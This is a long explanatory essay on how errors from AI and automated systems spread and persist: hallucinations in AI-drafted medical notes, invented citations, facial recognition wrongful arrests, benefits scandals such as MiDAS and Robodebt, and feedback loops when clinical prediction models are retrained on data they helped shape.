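AI errors in medical records are more likely to be false statements about the patient than invented references, because records seldom cite anything. Unlike an invented reference, a false statement about a patient can't be caught by searching a library catalogue. Many clinics now use *AI scribes*, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note.

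In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), clinicians compared 450 AI-written notes with the consultation transcripts. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) were hallucinations, and the clinicians rated 84 of these as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. Some of the hallucinations were invented outright, and others reversed the meaning of what somebody had said. The notes also left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts that they should have covered, and 286 of those omissions were major.

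An error rate of 1.47% per sentence adds up over a note of about 29 sentences. On average, the 18 experimental set-ups produced roughly one major hallucination for every five notes and nearly two major omissions for every three, though some set-ups did much worse than others. Asgari and colleagues, several of whom worked for a company that sells an AI scribe, report that their best set-ups made fewer major errors than earlier studies had found in notes written by people. Newer models may do better still.

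Doctors are supposed to correct an AI draft before they sign it. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested a similar task in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They gave 20 primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which had planted errors. The physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors and sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

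If doctors missed the same share of errors in notes, about 125 of the 187 major hallucinations in every 1,000 notes would reach the record. This is a rough estimate, because a doctor who has just spoken to the patient should catch more false statements than a physician reading about a fictional one. Omissions may be harder to catch, because the doctor has to remember something that isn't on the screen.

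Once a mistake is in a medical record, ordinary copying spreads it. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (2022), Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia analysed more than 100 million notes written in one American health system between 2015 and 2020. Half of the text duplicated text already in the same patient's record, and nearly half of the duplicated text came from a note by a different author.

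Suppose a patient tells her family doctor that penicillin gave her a severe rash, and the AI scribe writes "no drug allergies". A surgeon copies the line into his assessment before an operation, and a junior doctor copies it into the admission note. A pharmacist who later looks up the patient's allergies will find the same line in three doctors' notes, which look like three separate confirmations, although only the family doctor asked her about allergies.

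A recording of the consultation would show whether an AI-written medical note is accurate, but the recording may no longer exist. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that Nabla, whose AI scribe had by then transcribed an estimated seven million medical visits, deletes the original audio for data safety. Protecting patients' privacy is a good reason to delete it, but afterwards the note can be checked only against what the doctor and patient remember.

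### References in research papers

References to works that do not exist seem to have become much more common in academic papers. The Next Web cites a study published in *Nature*, which found at least one potentially hallucinated citation in 2.6% of papers from 2025, up from 0.3% of those from 2024. It adds an estimate for all scholarly work published in 2025, about seven million items, of which over 110,000 would have invalid references at the same rate. These figures are inconsistent, since 2.6% of seven million is 182,000, and 110,000 is only about 1.6%. They may come from different samples or use different definitions of an invalid reference. The true share is probably between 1% and 3%.

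GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI text, got a similar figure for a single conference, NeurIPS 2025, one of the leading conferences on AI. It examined more than 4,000 accepted papers and found over 100 hallucinated citations in at least 53 of them, or about 1.3% of the papers examined. Experts on the technology wrote these papers, and other experts reviewed them before the conference accepted them.

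These rates are far lower than the models' own error rates. In another study that The Next Web cites, only 26.5% of AI-generated references were entirely correct. Many of the rest presumably had smaller faults, such as a wrong year, and models that can search the web do better than those writing from memory. The gap also suggests that most researchers either don't take references from a model or check them when they do.

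A fake reference can start to look real when people cite it. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, creates entries for works that it finds only in other papers' reference lists, so a student who searches for an invented article may find an entry for it with a citation count. This happened before chatbots existed. In *The mystery of the phantom reference* (2017), Anne-Wil Harzing, who studies academic publishing, traced an article that nearly 400 papers had cited. It was a made-up example in a publisher's instructions for formatting references, and authors who cited it had apparently left it in their papers by accident.

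Meaningless phrases can spread in the same way. In a 2025 article for The Conversation, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri traced the history of "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist. The phrase probably began when software scanned two papers from the 1950s and joined "vegetative" in one column of text to "electron microscopy" in the next. Decades later, it turned up in papers by Iranian scientists, perhaps because "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique, was mistranslated. The Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, the phrase was in 22 papers. Some language models have learned it from their training data and now complete sentences with it.

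The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" entered the scientific literature through a scanning fault and probably a mistranslation, before AI was involved. A paper that uses it may be the work of a chatbot, a translator or a scientist who copied from a colleague. Publishers reacted differently. When the phrase appeared in one of Elsevier's journals, the company first defended it as a legitimate way to describe microscopy of vegetative structures, then issued a correction. By then, the phrase had the support of peer-reviewed papers and a large publisher, although no such microscope exists.

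### How many errors do these counts miss?

Most AI errors in documents probably go uncounted, though nobody knows what share. For a fake citation to enter Charlotin's database, somebody has to notice it and tell the court, the court has to mention it in a decision, and Charlotin has to find the decision. If each of these four steps happened 70% of the time, which seems generous, the database would contain only about 24% of the fakes (0.7⁴). UNC Law Library likewise writes that "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught".

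A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though these tools look up real documents before they answer. Lawyers will have caught many of those errors before filing, and the tools may have improved. But if even a small fraction of the errors reaches the courts, a few cases a day worldwide is a low number.

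The counts are also skewed towards references to articles that don't exist, because these are easy to prove and software can search for thousands of references at once. It takes an expert to detect that a real article doesn't support the claim, as with the rule-breaking emissions figures that most people accepted in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. Of the five faulty footnotes in the HHS notices, only two referred to works that do not exist in any form. If that proportion were typical, a count of invented works would miss 60% of the bad references. It would also miss every false statement that has no reference.

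Even a document that has been in the news may not have been fully checked. When Malatsi withdrew the South African policy, nobody had publicly confirmed that its other 61 references were genuine.

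## Why do institutions go on acting on outputs that are wrong?

Police forces and benefits offices have gone on acting on wrong outputs for months or years, even though a false accusation should come to light sooner than a fake reference. A fake reference can stay in a report for years because few readers have a reason to check it, whereas an accused person will object and officials can look for more evidence. These errors persist partly because of automation bias in individual staff and partly because of how the institutions gather evidence and deal with objections.

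### How a face match produces its own confirmation

Police facial recognition software compares a picture of an unknown suspect, often a still from a security camera, with a gallery of mugshots or driving-licence photos. It returns the most similar faces, even if the suspect is not in the gallery. Detectives may then show a witness a photo line-up, which in the United States usually contains the person the software found and five "fillers", whom the police know to be innocent. The software returned this person because he looks like the culprit, and a witness who picks him may do so for the same reason. The police then seem to have two pieces of evidence against him, but the two may not be independent.

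Suppose the odds that a particular man is guilty are 1 to 1,000 before the search. Each piece of evidence multiplies those odds by the chance of seeing it if he is guilty, divided by the chance of seeing it if he is innocent. For the line-up, the second chance should be calculated for an innocent man who already resembles the culprit, because the software would not have found him otherwise.

| Evidence | Factor | Odds of guilt | Probability of guilt |
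|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Face match | × 100 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Match and identification, as the detective counts them | × 10 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Match and identification, allowing for the resemblance | × 2 | 1 to 5 | 17% |

Five out of six men in the suspect's position would be innocent, but the detective thinks he is as likely to be guilty as not.

The factors in this example are invented, but *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to the last one. The researchers had 104 students learn a man's face by sorting photographs and then look for him among six photos, shown one at a time. Some line-ups included him. In others, they had replaced him with the most similar face the software found in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or 24,000 photos.

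When the right man was present, students picked him 54.9% of the time. They picked the innocent lookalike 8.2% of the time if he came from the smallest gallery and 20.2% if he came from the largest. An identification would multiply the odds of guilt by about 6.7 with the smallest gallery (54.9 ÷ 8.2) but only 2.7 with the largest. In the example above, the probability of guilt would be 40% with the smallest gallery and 21% with the largest. The search that led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man in 2020 covered about 49 million photos, so the factor in real cases could be even lower.

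The experiment used only eight target faces, all of Black men, and none of the students had witnessed a crime. *Unfair Lineups Make Witnesses More Likely to Confuse Innocent and Guilty Suspects* supports the general point with a much larger experiment. It tested 8,925 people and found that when a suspect stood out from the fillers, people were more willing to pick that suspect and worse at telling the guilty from the innocent. Argueta and colleagues also argue that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes. Their evidence is weaker here, because the confidence ratings include people who picked a filler, and chance could explain the difference between the largest and smallest galleries.

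### The evidence that never reached the judge

In August 2024, police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman, on suspicion of trying to lure a girl out of a McDonald's more than 300 miles from his home. In a court filing of 30 November 2026, Dillon's lawyers allege that a sheriff's officer searched for the suspect using phone pictures of a screen playing the security footage, then emailed the result as a match with the line "Similarity: 93%" (Torpey, 2026, *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested*). That figure measures how alike two images are, not the chance that they show the same person. A Washington Post investigation found police elsewhere calling an uncorroborated result a "100% match" (described in Fortune, 2025).

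Three days after the match, an analyst in the same sheriff's office ran the suspect's picture through several facial recognition programs and found no match. According to the filing, no one compared the two results or told the investigating officer about the second. The victim thought the culprit was over 60, but the other people in the line-up were about 44 to 54, close to Dillon's age. Police showed the line-up only to the restaurant's manager, who had not seen the encounter. If that is true, her choice added almost no evidence beyond the match. Licence plate readers had no record of Dillon's vehicles in the area, and the officer left this out of his warrant application.

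These are one side's claims. The city opposes the new filing, and its police department has pointed out that prosecutors decide whether a warrant request goes ahead. The missing plate records don't prove much by themselves, since a man can travel in somebody else's car. But a judge who saw the match and the identification, and none of the evidence that contradicted them, had little reason to refuse the warrant. Prosecutors dropped the charges two months after the arrest.

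The same sheriff's office has also defended the arrest of Jalil Richardson, who spent more than 50 days in jail accused of stealing a vehicle before his time sheets showed that he had been at work in North Carolina. Common Dreams quotes the office's reply that it was inaccurate to blame AI, because the victim had picked Richardson out of a line-up. The office was treating the line-up as a separate check on the software.

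A facial recognition match can also seem more reliable as it passes between offices. Yu and Wessler, lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, describe how someone on a mailing list for investigators ran a bank's photo of a fraudster through facial recognition and sent back the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. The bank's investigator told police in one Maryland county that the identification came from facial recognition, but told two other counties only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case. Williams, who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

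Yu and Wessler list 14 known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States. In at least seven, a witness picked the match from a line-up. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the total at 15 by June 2026. The ACLU represents Dillon and campaigns against the technology, and its list can't show how often matches are wrong because it doesn't count the searches that led police to the right person. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, because many defendants never learn that software picked them out. Criminal Legal News describes how the official account omits the search once police have found other evidence.

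In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let a man's lawsuit proceed against the detective who had arrested him after a face match. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The protection this gives depends largely on what counts as corroboration. Indiana has a stricter rule that bars police who find a suspect through facial recognition from holding a line-up until they have other evidence against that person.

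### When the accused person has to disprove the output

Dillon at least knew what the police accused him of, and prosecutors still had to prove it. In three large benefits scandals, the government treated a computer's finding as correct unless the person affected could show otherwise.

Michigan's unemployment office launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software searched claimants' records for discrepancies and sent a questionnaire to the people it flagged. According to the appeal ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, published on FindLaw, fixed "logic trees" then helped decide who had committed fraud. Failing to return the questionnaire or ticking certain answers led to a finding of fraud, which became final if the claimant did not protest within 30 days. Michigan charged a penalty of four times the disputed sum, so a person accused of wrongly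 taking $3,000 could owe $15,000 in total.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of the agency's own review of 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed.

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

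Altogether, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. The investigators' cases may have been stronger, so we can't tell from the table how many errors they caught, but they clearly missed thousands. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat, so MiDAS was often right about the overpayment and wrong about the fraud. Neither a mismatch between two sets of records nor an unanswered letter can show what somebody intended.

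Only 4,955 further cases had gone through appeals, about 7% of the total. An official would have been badly mistaken to assume that people in the other 93% accepted the findings. Some may not have known about them. Michelle Davison, who sued, said she learned that the state considered her a fraudster when the tax authorities told her they had seized her refund. The appeal court later found that the agency had sent her and three other claimants questionnaires and notices well before it took any money. Both accounts can be true, because a letter about benefits that stopped long ago may go to an old address.

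### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2016, looked for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year or the period of employment, and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 between July, when the Australian tax year starts, and December, then lost her job and truthfully reported no earnings while on benefits from January to June. If her employer's record covered the whole tax year, the software assigned her A$500 in each of the 26 fortnights, which made it look as if she had hidden half her income.

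Before Robodebt, government staff would often have asked the employer for the missing details. Under the scheme, the department told former claimants to supply them, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier, and used their average income if they didn't. In 2021, the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. It had collected around A$751 million of that.

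The Dutch affair involved parents who received help with childcare costs. From 2013, the tax office used a model trained on earlier cases to give each application a risk score. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores but could not see the reasons for those scores. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the office had unlawfully included Dutch citizenship status among the model's inputs.

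The score led to an investigation, but people's decisions and the rules caused most of the harm that followed. If parents could not document that they had paid their own share of the costs, the tax office often reclaimed the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Officials also picked out many families without the model, by investigating whole childcare agencies. Some accounts of the affair therefore wrongly blame an algorithm for every family's ruin.

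| | MiDAS | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Fixed rules | Fixed rules | Learned risk score, followed by staff decisions and strict repayment rules |
| People affected | 49,910 accused of fraud, many wrongly | About 433,000 with unlawful debts | Roughly 40,000 parents officially recognised as victims |
| Start | October 2013 | 2016 | Risk score from 2013 |
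| Turning point | Automatic fraud decisions stopped in August 2015 | Government conceded a test case in November 2019 | Highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in October 2019 |
| Putting it right | Review finished in August 2017 | Government announced refunds in May 2020 | Compensation still under way in 2025 |

MiDAS and Robodebt don't show how often current AI makes mistakes, because neither system was trained on data. They were also easier to challenge in one respect. Anyone who understood Robodebt's averaging could show with a single payslip why it was wrong, whereas a learned risk score may come with no reason that an applicant could dispute. But the way the offices used the results is still relevant to current AI. An office that opens a debt automatically and waits for the debtor to object will collect money from innocent people, whether the finding comes from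 a spreadsheet or a language model.

### Warnings that reached the wrong desk

People inside all three governments had warnings long before the systems stopped. In Michigan, Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the policy unit, testified that he had advised against the decision trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan notes that it is unclear which of two directors received his advice. Government Technology reports that records show officials should have known about a problem with the system's data more than a year before they stopped the automatic decisions.

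The director finally switched off MiDAS's automated fraud decisions after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. She did not accept that the method had been illegal. When the US Department of Labor wrote in September 2015 that an automated system may not decide fraud cases, she replied that her staff had searched the regulations and found no such limit. The department formally found a violation two months later.

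Claimants who objected often reached someone who could not help. The head of the unit that collected overpayments testified that she had no power to stop a collection. Her staff told callers who asked about the fraud finding to hang up and ring customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its free numbers. The unit that handled bankrupt claimants had no procedure for checking whether a fraud finding was valid, and its manager did not know that a computer had been making the findings. Both managers did narrow jobs and assumed that someone else had determined whether the debts were real. The court dismissed the claims against them.

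In Australia, government lawyers advised in 2014 that income averaging did not fit the law. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against debts based on it. The department cancelled or recalculated those debts but did not appeal, so no court had to decide whether the method was lawful. It kept using the method on everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) described the scheme as "neither fair nor legal". In the Netherlands, the lawyer Eva González Pérez began contesting cases in 2014, and the national ombudsman called for compensation for a group of parents in 2017. Most other families had to wait until after a parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020.

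These warnings were less welcome because going back to individual checks would have meant giving up savings and hiring people. The Australian government had counted on Robodebt to save more than A$1 billion, and the scheme could send up to 20,000 letters a week, about as many as staff had previously handled in a year. Michigan's computer system cost $47 million, and FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) reports that the state had designed it to run "efficiently and without human intervention".

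The usual way of counting savings also rewards errors. Suppose an office demands $1,000 from each of 100 people who owe nothing. If seven appeal successfully and the others pay, its accounts show $93,000 recovered. An accurate system would have recovered nothing from these people, so a manager comparing the two would prefer the inaccurate one. The refunds come years later, often out of another manager's budget.

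### A chatbot and a use-of-force report

AI can also write the official account that a complainant has to overcome. In November 2025, US District Judge Sara Ellis criticised immigration agents' accounts of their use of force in the Chicago area. *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’* (Lauer, 2025) describes a footnote in her opinion about a body camera video in which an agent gave ChatGPT a short description and several images and asked it to write the narrative for a report.

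A chatbot has only the details of the encounter that the agent supplies, so anything it adds is a guess. A supervisor who later reads the report may take that guess for the agent's memory. Ellis wrote only that the use of AI "may explain" the inaccuracies, and an agent can write a false report without AI. But the report could be checked against the video because the video existed independently of it, whereas a second report based on the first would not have provided a check.

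### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam had the Dutch scandal in mind when it developed Smart Check, a learned model meant to pick out welfare applications for closer investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published an account of the project in 2025. The city had consulted outside experts and welfare recipients, left nationality and gender out of the model's inputs, and tested how often the model wrongly flagged people from different groups.

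The first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The developers reweighted the training data, which largely removed the difference in tests. In 2023, the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women more often than men. The model also did not clearly outperform the caseworkers. The city ended the project that November.

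Amsterdam's model was probably easier to stop than Robodebt for two reasons. The city had decided in advance to measure wrongful flags, so the evidence of failure came from its own staff and did not depend on applicants' complaints. The model was also still a pilot, and the city did not yet rely on it for savings. Stopping it did not necessarily make the process fair, because the decisions went back to caseworkers, and the model had learned its first bias from their past investigations.

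## What happens when a model's outputs shape the data that later models learn from?

Amsterdam's welfare model learned its first bias from caseworkers' past investigations. Once an institution has used a model for a few years, its records also reflect the model's advice, and a new model trained on those records can learn the old one's mistakes. Staff who have picked up a model's bias also add biased decisions to the records, even when they decide without the model.

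### Two opposite loops

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the doctors don't offer ECMO and the patient dies. Over the next five years, similar patients also die without being offered ECMO, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance. If ECMO improves enough during those years to save many of them, the hospital's records won't show it.

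A prediction is *self-fulfilling* when it leads to actions that make it come true, so that the data appear to confirm it. The action can cause the outcome, as with ECMO, or only put it in the records, as when a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis and enters it in the patient's file.

In the opposite, *self-defeating* loop, a correct warning looks false because somebody acted on it. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model predicting that a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays stable. An analyst who later compares predictions with outcomes will count a false alarm, and a model retrained on the case will learn that such patients are at fairly low risk. More effective treatment therefore makes the model look less accurate, and a hospital might withdraw it for that reason.

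Both loops can run in the same hospital. They don't cancel out, because one raises the predicted risk of people who were never in danger and the other lowers it for people who were in danger.

### One round of retraining

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a certain condition. A model flags all 100 but also wrongly flags 45 of the other 900, a *false positive rate* of 5%. Clinicians accept half of the wrong flags and record those patients as having the condition.

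recorded cases = 100 + (0.5 × 45) = 122.5, or about 12.2% of patients

The true figure is 10%. The next model learns from these records that half of the patients who resemble the 45 have the condition, so it will flag every such patient.

The hospital may try to limit false alarms by setting the new model's cut-off so that it flags 5% of the 877.5 patients recorded as healthy, or about 44 people. But half of the 45 wrong flags are recorded as correct, so the model can flag all 45 and about 21 more healthy people before it reaches the limit. Among the next 1,000 patients it wrongly flags 66, so its actual false positive rate is 7.4%, although the hospital still measures 5%. If clinicians again accept half of the wrong flags, the share of patients recorded as having the condition rises to 13.3%. Also training on older, unaffected records would slow this increase.

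In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this loop using data from 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. About 10% of the patients had died, and the models had to predict which ones. In the simulation, a wrong prediction of death could lead doctors to switch from treatment to comfort care, after which the patient died. A wrong prediction of survival didn't change the records, because the patient was treated and died anyway.

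The models started with a false positive rate of 20%. When the simulated doctors followed every prediction, the rate kept rising as the researchers updated the models. In a test with a simple statistical model, more and more healthy patients ended up above the cut-off, but the order of the patients barely changed. The AUROC therefore stayed stable throughout, so a hospital that tracked only that measure would have missed the increase in false positives.

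False alarms grew more slowly when the doctors followed only some of the predictions. Adam and colleagues also simulated doctors who trusted a model less as its false positive rate rose. This loss of trust slowed the growth in false alarms for one type of model but not for another, whose cut-off kept rising with each update. The higher cut-off produced fewer false alarms on the old, clean records that the simulated doctors used to judge the model, so they trusted it more.

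Never updating a model doesn't solve the problem either. A model that the researchers left unchanged after 1997 did much worse than one retrained every year on clean records, because patients and treatments change. But it did better than one whose own errors had altered the records it was retrained on each year.

In a follow-up, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, looked at what makes the deterioration faster.

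- **Cut-off.** Choosing the cut-off that maximised a common accuracy score gave an initial false positive rate of 19%. A cut-off with a rate of 9% was slightly worse at first but gave better results on average after a few years of updates.
- **Complexity.** When the initial rate was 20%, a large neural network deteriorated much faster than a simple model, although it would have been the better of the two on clean data. A large network can fit individual wrong labels that a simple model has to ignore.
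- **Old data.** Frequent updates did little extra harm if the developers kept all the earlier data. They did much more if the developers trained only on the most recent cases.

The follow-up also warns that a model in this loop can seem to improve, because it gets better at predicting its own earlier outputs. As a safety check before switching a model on, hospitals commonly do a trial run in which staff don't see the predictions, but this can't reveal the problem.

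Adam and colleagues call their 2020 work a worst-case analysis. On a real ward, doctors who followed every prediction, as the simulations assume, would have caused the deaths of a fifth of the patients who could have survived, and someone would very likely have objected. The simulations show clearly how the loop works and why the usual statistics don't detect it, but a hospital can't use them to predict how fast its own model would get worse.

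### When prevented deaths change the records

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) mainly simulated the self-defeating loop, using data from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They set each model to flag 90% of the patients who would have the bad outcome, then measured its *specificity*, the share of the other patients it did not flag.

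| What the simulated hospital did | Measure | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained a model that predicts death once | Specificity | 9% to 39% |
| Built a model that predicts death after using one that predicts kidney injury | Specificity | 8% to 15% |
| Used both models at the same time | Effective accuracy | 1% to 28% |

These are relative losses. The 39% loss is a fall in specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, according to an earlier version of the study, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022). Of every 100 patients who survived, the original model wrongly flagged 56 and the retrained one 73. Only 5% of the correct alerts in this simulation had prevented a death.

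The second row shows that a model can damage the data for a different model. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. A model that helps doctors prevent kidney injuries also prevents some of these deaths. Developers who later build a model to predict death will then train it on altered records, perhaps without knowing that the kidney model exists.

The third row instead measures effective accuracy. When staff act on one model's alert, the patient's condition changes and the other model's prediction becomes outdated. Effective accuracy counts every outdated prediction as a failure, although some would still turn out to be right. It fell most when staff acted on 75% of the correct alerts, and hardly changed when they acted on 10%.

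The 39% figure also needs some caution. When alerts prevent deaths, the model's misses make up a larger share of the deaths that remain in the records, so a hospital that insists on catching 90% of deaths has to lower its cut-off and flag more survivors. But this effect should be small if only 5% of correct alerts prevent a death. Suppose a model catches 90 of 100 deaths, and doctors then prevent 4.5 of those 90. The records then contain 85.5 deaths that the model caught and 10 that it missed, so its measured catch rate falls only from 90% to 89.5%.

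Another assumption probably contributed. Vaid and colleagues supposed that staff neglected patients whom the model rated as safe, and that 1% of those correctly rated as safe died as a result. If one patient in ten would otherwise die, this adds about four deaths for every 100. Nearly all of the added deaths are in people who look healthy, and a model can catch them only by flagging a great many others. Vaid and colleagues argue that retraining can impair a model even without neglect. They also report that performance swung widely from one retraining to the next, so a single result is a weak guide. Averaged over all retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when 5% of correct alerts prevented a death, and to 0.41 when 50% did.

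### How a model can stay accurate while it harms patients

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that a hospital can check a model's accuracy after a year of use and still fail to detect that the model is harmful. In their example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre starts reserving it for the patients for whom a model predicts the longest survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds the treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

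With invented numbers for 1,000 patients of each kind, the result looks like this.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour, alive after six months | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing tumour, alive after six months | 40% | 25% |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Using the model has led to 150 more deaths within six months, but its AUROC has gone up. The model ranks patients with slow-growing tumours above the others, and withholding treatment has widened the real difference between the two groups.

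A calibration check would show that something had changed, because the model still predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 25% survive. But it would not show whether the change was for the worse, because the predictions would be just as far off if the model had led doctors to a better treatment that raised survival to 55%. Correcting the prediction to 25% would make the model well calibrated again, but it would also give doctors even more reason to withhold radiotherapy.

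van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a more surprising result. If a model was calibrated on the old records and is still calibrated after the hospital starts using it, then it has done nothing for patients. Either no one's treatment has changed, or it has changed only for people to whom the treatment makes no difference. Good calibration after a year of use, which most hospitals would find reassuring, can therefore be a sign that the model is useless for treatment decisions.

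A change in AUROC can mean benefit or harm, depending on what the hospital did before. If it used to treat everyone and now withholds treatment from patients with a poor outlook, a rise means harm. If it used to treat no one and now treats high-risk patients, a fall means the treatment is working, because those patients' outcomes have become more like everyone else's. These rules hold only in a simple setting, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. For real hospitals, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to some caregivers at random and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

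They also suggest that successful treatment could explain some poor results of models already in use, and give the Michigan test of Epic's sepsis model as an example. But successful treatment is unlikely to explain most of that result. The model missed two-thirds of the recorded cases. For it to have caught half of all cases, including prevented ones that were never recorded, doctors would have had to prevent 866 cases because of its alerts, more than the 843 recorded cases it caught.

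The ECMO and radiotherapy examples are hypothetical, but doctors who treat coma patients have long faced the same difficulty. Many patients remain unconscious after a cardiac arrest, and doctors use tests to predict whether they will recover. If the predicted outcome is poor, the doctors and the family may decide to withdraw life support. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes this decision as the main cause of death in these patients after the first 24 hours. Once life support is withdrawn, the patient dies whether the prediction was right or wrong, so nobody can tell afterwards which it was.

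Researchers who develop a new test, such as software that analyses brain waves, compare its predictions with these recorded deaths. One established test of nerve signals has an estimated false positive rate of 7.7%. If it wrongly predicts a poor outcome and doctors withdraw life support, a new test that repeated the mistake will score better than one that correctly predicted recovery. Keeping the new test's results from the doctors doesn't prevent this, because they are acting on the old test. Mertens and colleagues see no easy solution. The direct way to check a poor prognosis is to continue treatment, which for many patients would mean survival in a state that they and their families wanted to avoid.

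### Performative prediction

Machine learning researchers study both loops under the name *performative prediction*, which means a prediction that influences what it predicts. Ordinary training assumes that the data come from one fixed source. In performative prediction, the data depend on the model in use. If D(h) stands for the cases and outcomes that arise while an institution uses model h, then retraining means

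next model = the model with the lowest average error on D(current model)

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it helped produce gives back the same model. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) credits Perdomo and colleagues (2020) with showing that repeated retraining settles on such a model if the model's influence on the data is small enough.

Hardt splits the average outcome into a part unrelated to the model and a part the model causes.

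average outcome = s + β × prediction

His example is a website that predicts how long people will watch a video and gives videos with high predictions a more prominent place. Suppose people would watch a certain video for 10 minutes on its merits (s = 10), and each predicted minute adds half a minute of viewing (β = 0.5). A model trained before the website used any predictions says 10 minutes, and people then watch for 15. The retrained model says 15, and people watch for 17.5. The numbers approach

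s ÷ (1 − β) = 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 minutes

At 20 minutes, the prediction matches the outcome exactly, although the model causes half of the viewing. A stable model can therefore appear perfectly accurate and still be wrong about the video's merits. A negative β makes the loop self-defeating. With β = −0.5, the predictions swing up and down and settle at about 6.7 minutes. If β is 1 or more, the predictions grow without limit.

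Hardt proves that developers can stop this growth by adding a penalty for large predictions during training. If β is the same for every video, the predictions then settle at a fixed multiple of s no matter how strong the model's influence is, so they rank the videos correctly even though the individual values are inaccurate.

The ranking can go wrong when β varies. Take two videos that each deserve 10 minutes. If β is 0.2 for one and 0.6 for the other, the stable predictions without a penalty are 12.5 and 25 minutes, and the website's data will match both predictions. The same could happen to two groups of people if an institution reacts more strongly to its predictions about one of them. Hardt's result also requires that s still affects the recorded outcomes. In the ECMO example, the hospital no longer gives the treatment to transplant patients, so its new records contain no information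 about how well the treatment would work for them.

### Predictive policing

Police forces have used software that predicts where crime will happen based on records of past crime. Officers find more crime where they patrol, and the software then uses what they found to recommend where to patrol next.

Suppose a city has 100 patrols and two districts, and a patrol in district A finds 11 crimes a month while one in district B finds 10. The city starts with 50 patrols in each district and then divides them every month in proportion to the crimes found the month before. The ratio of patrols in A to patrols in B grows by a factor of 1.1 each month. After ten months, A has 72 patrols, and after 50 months, it has 99. Dividing the patrols in proportion to the real crime rates would put 52 in A.

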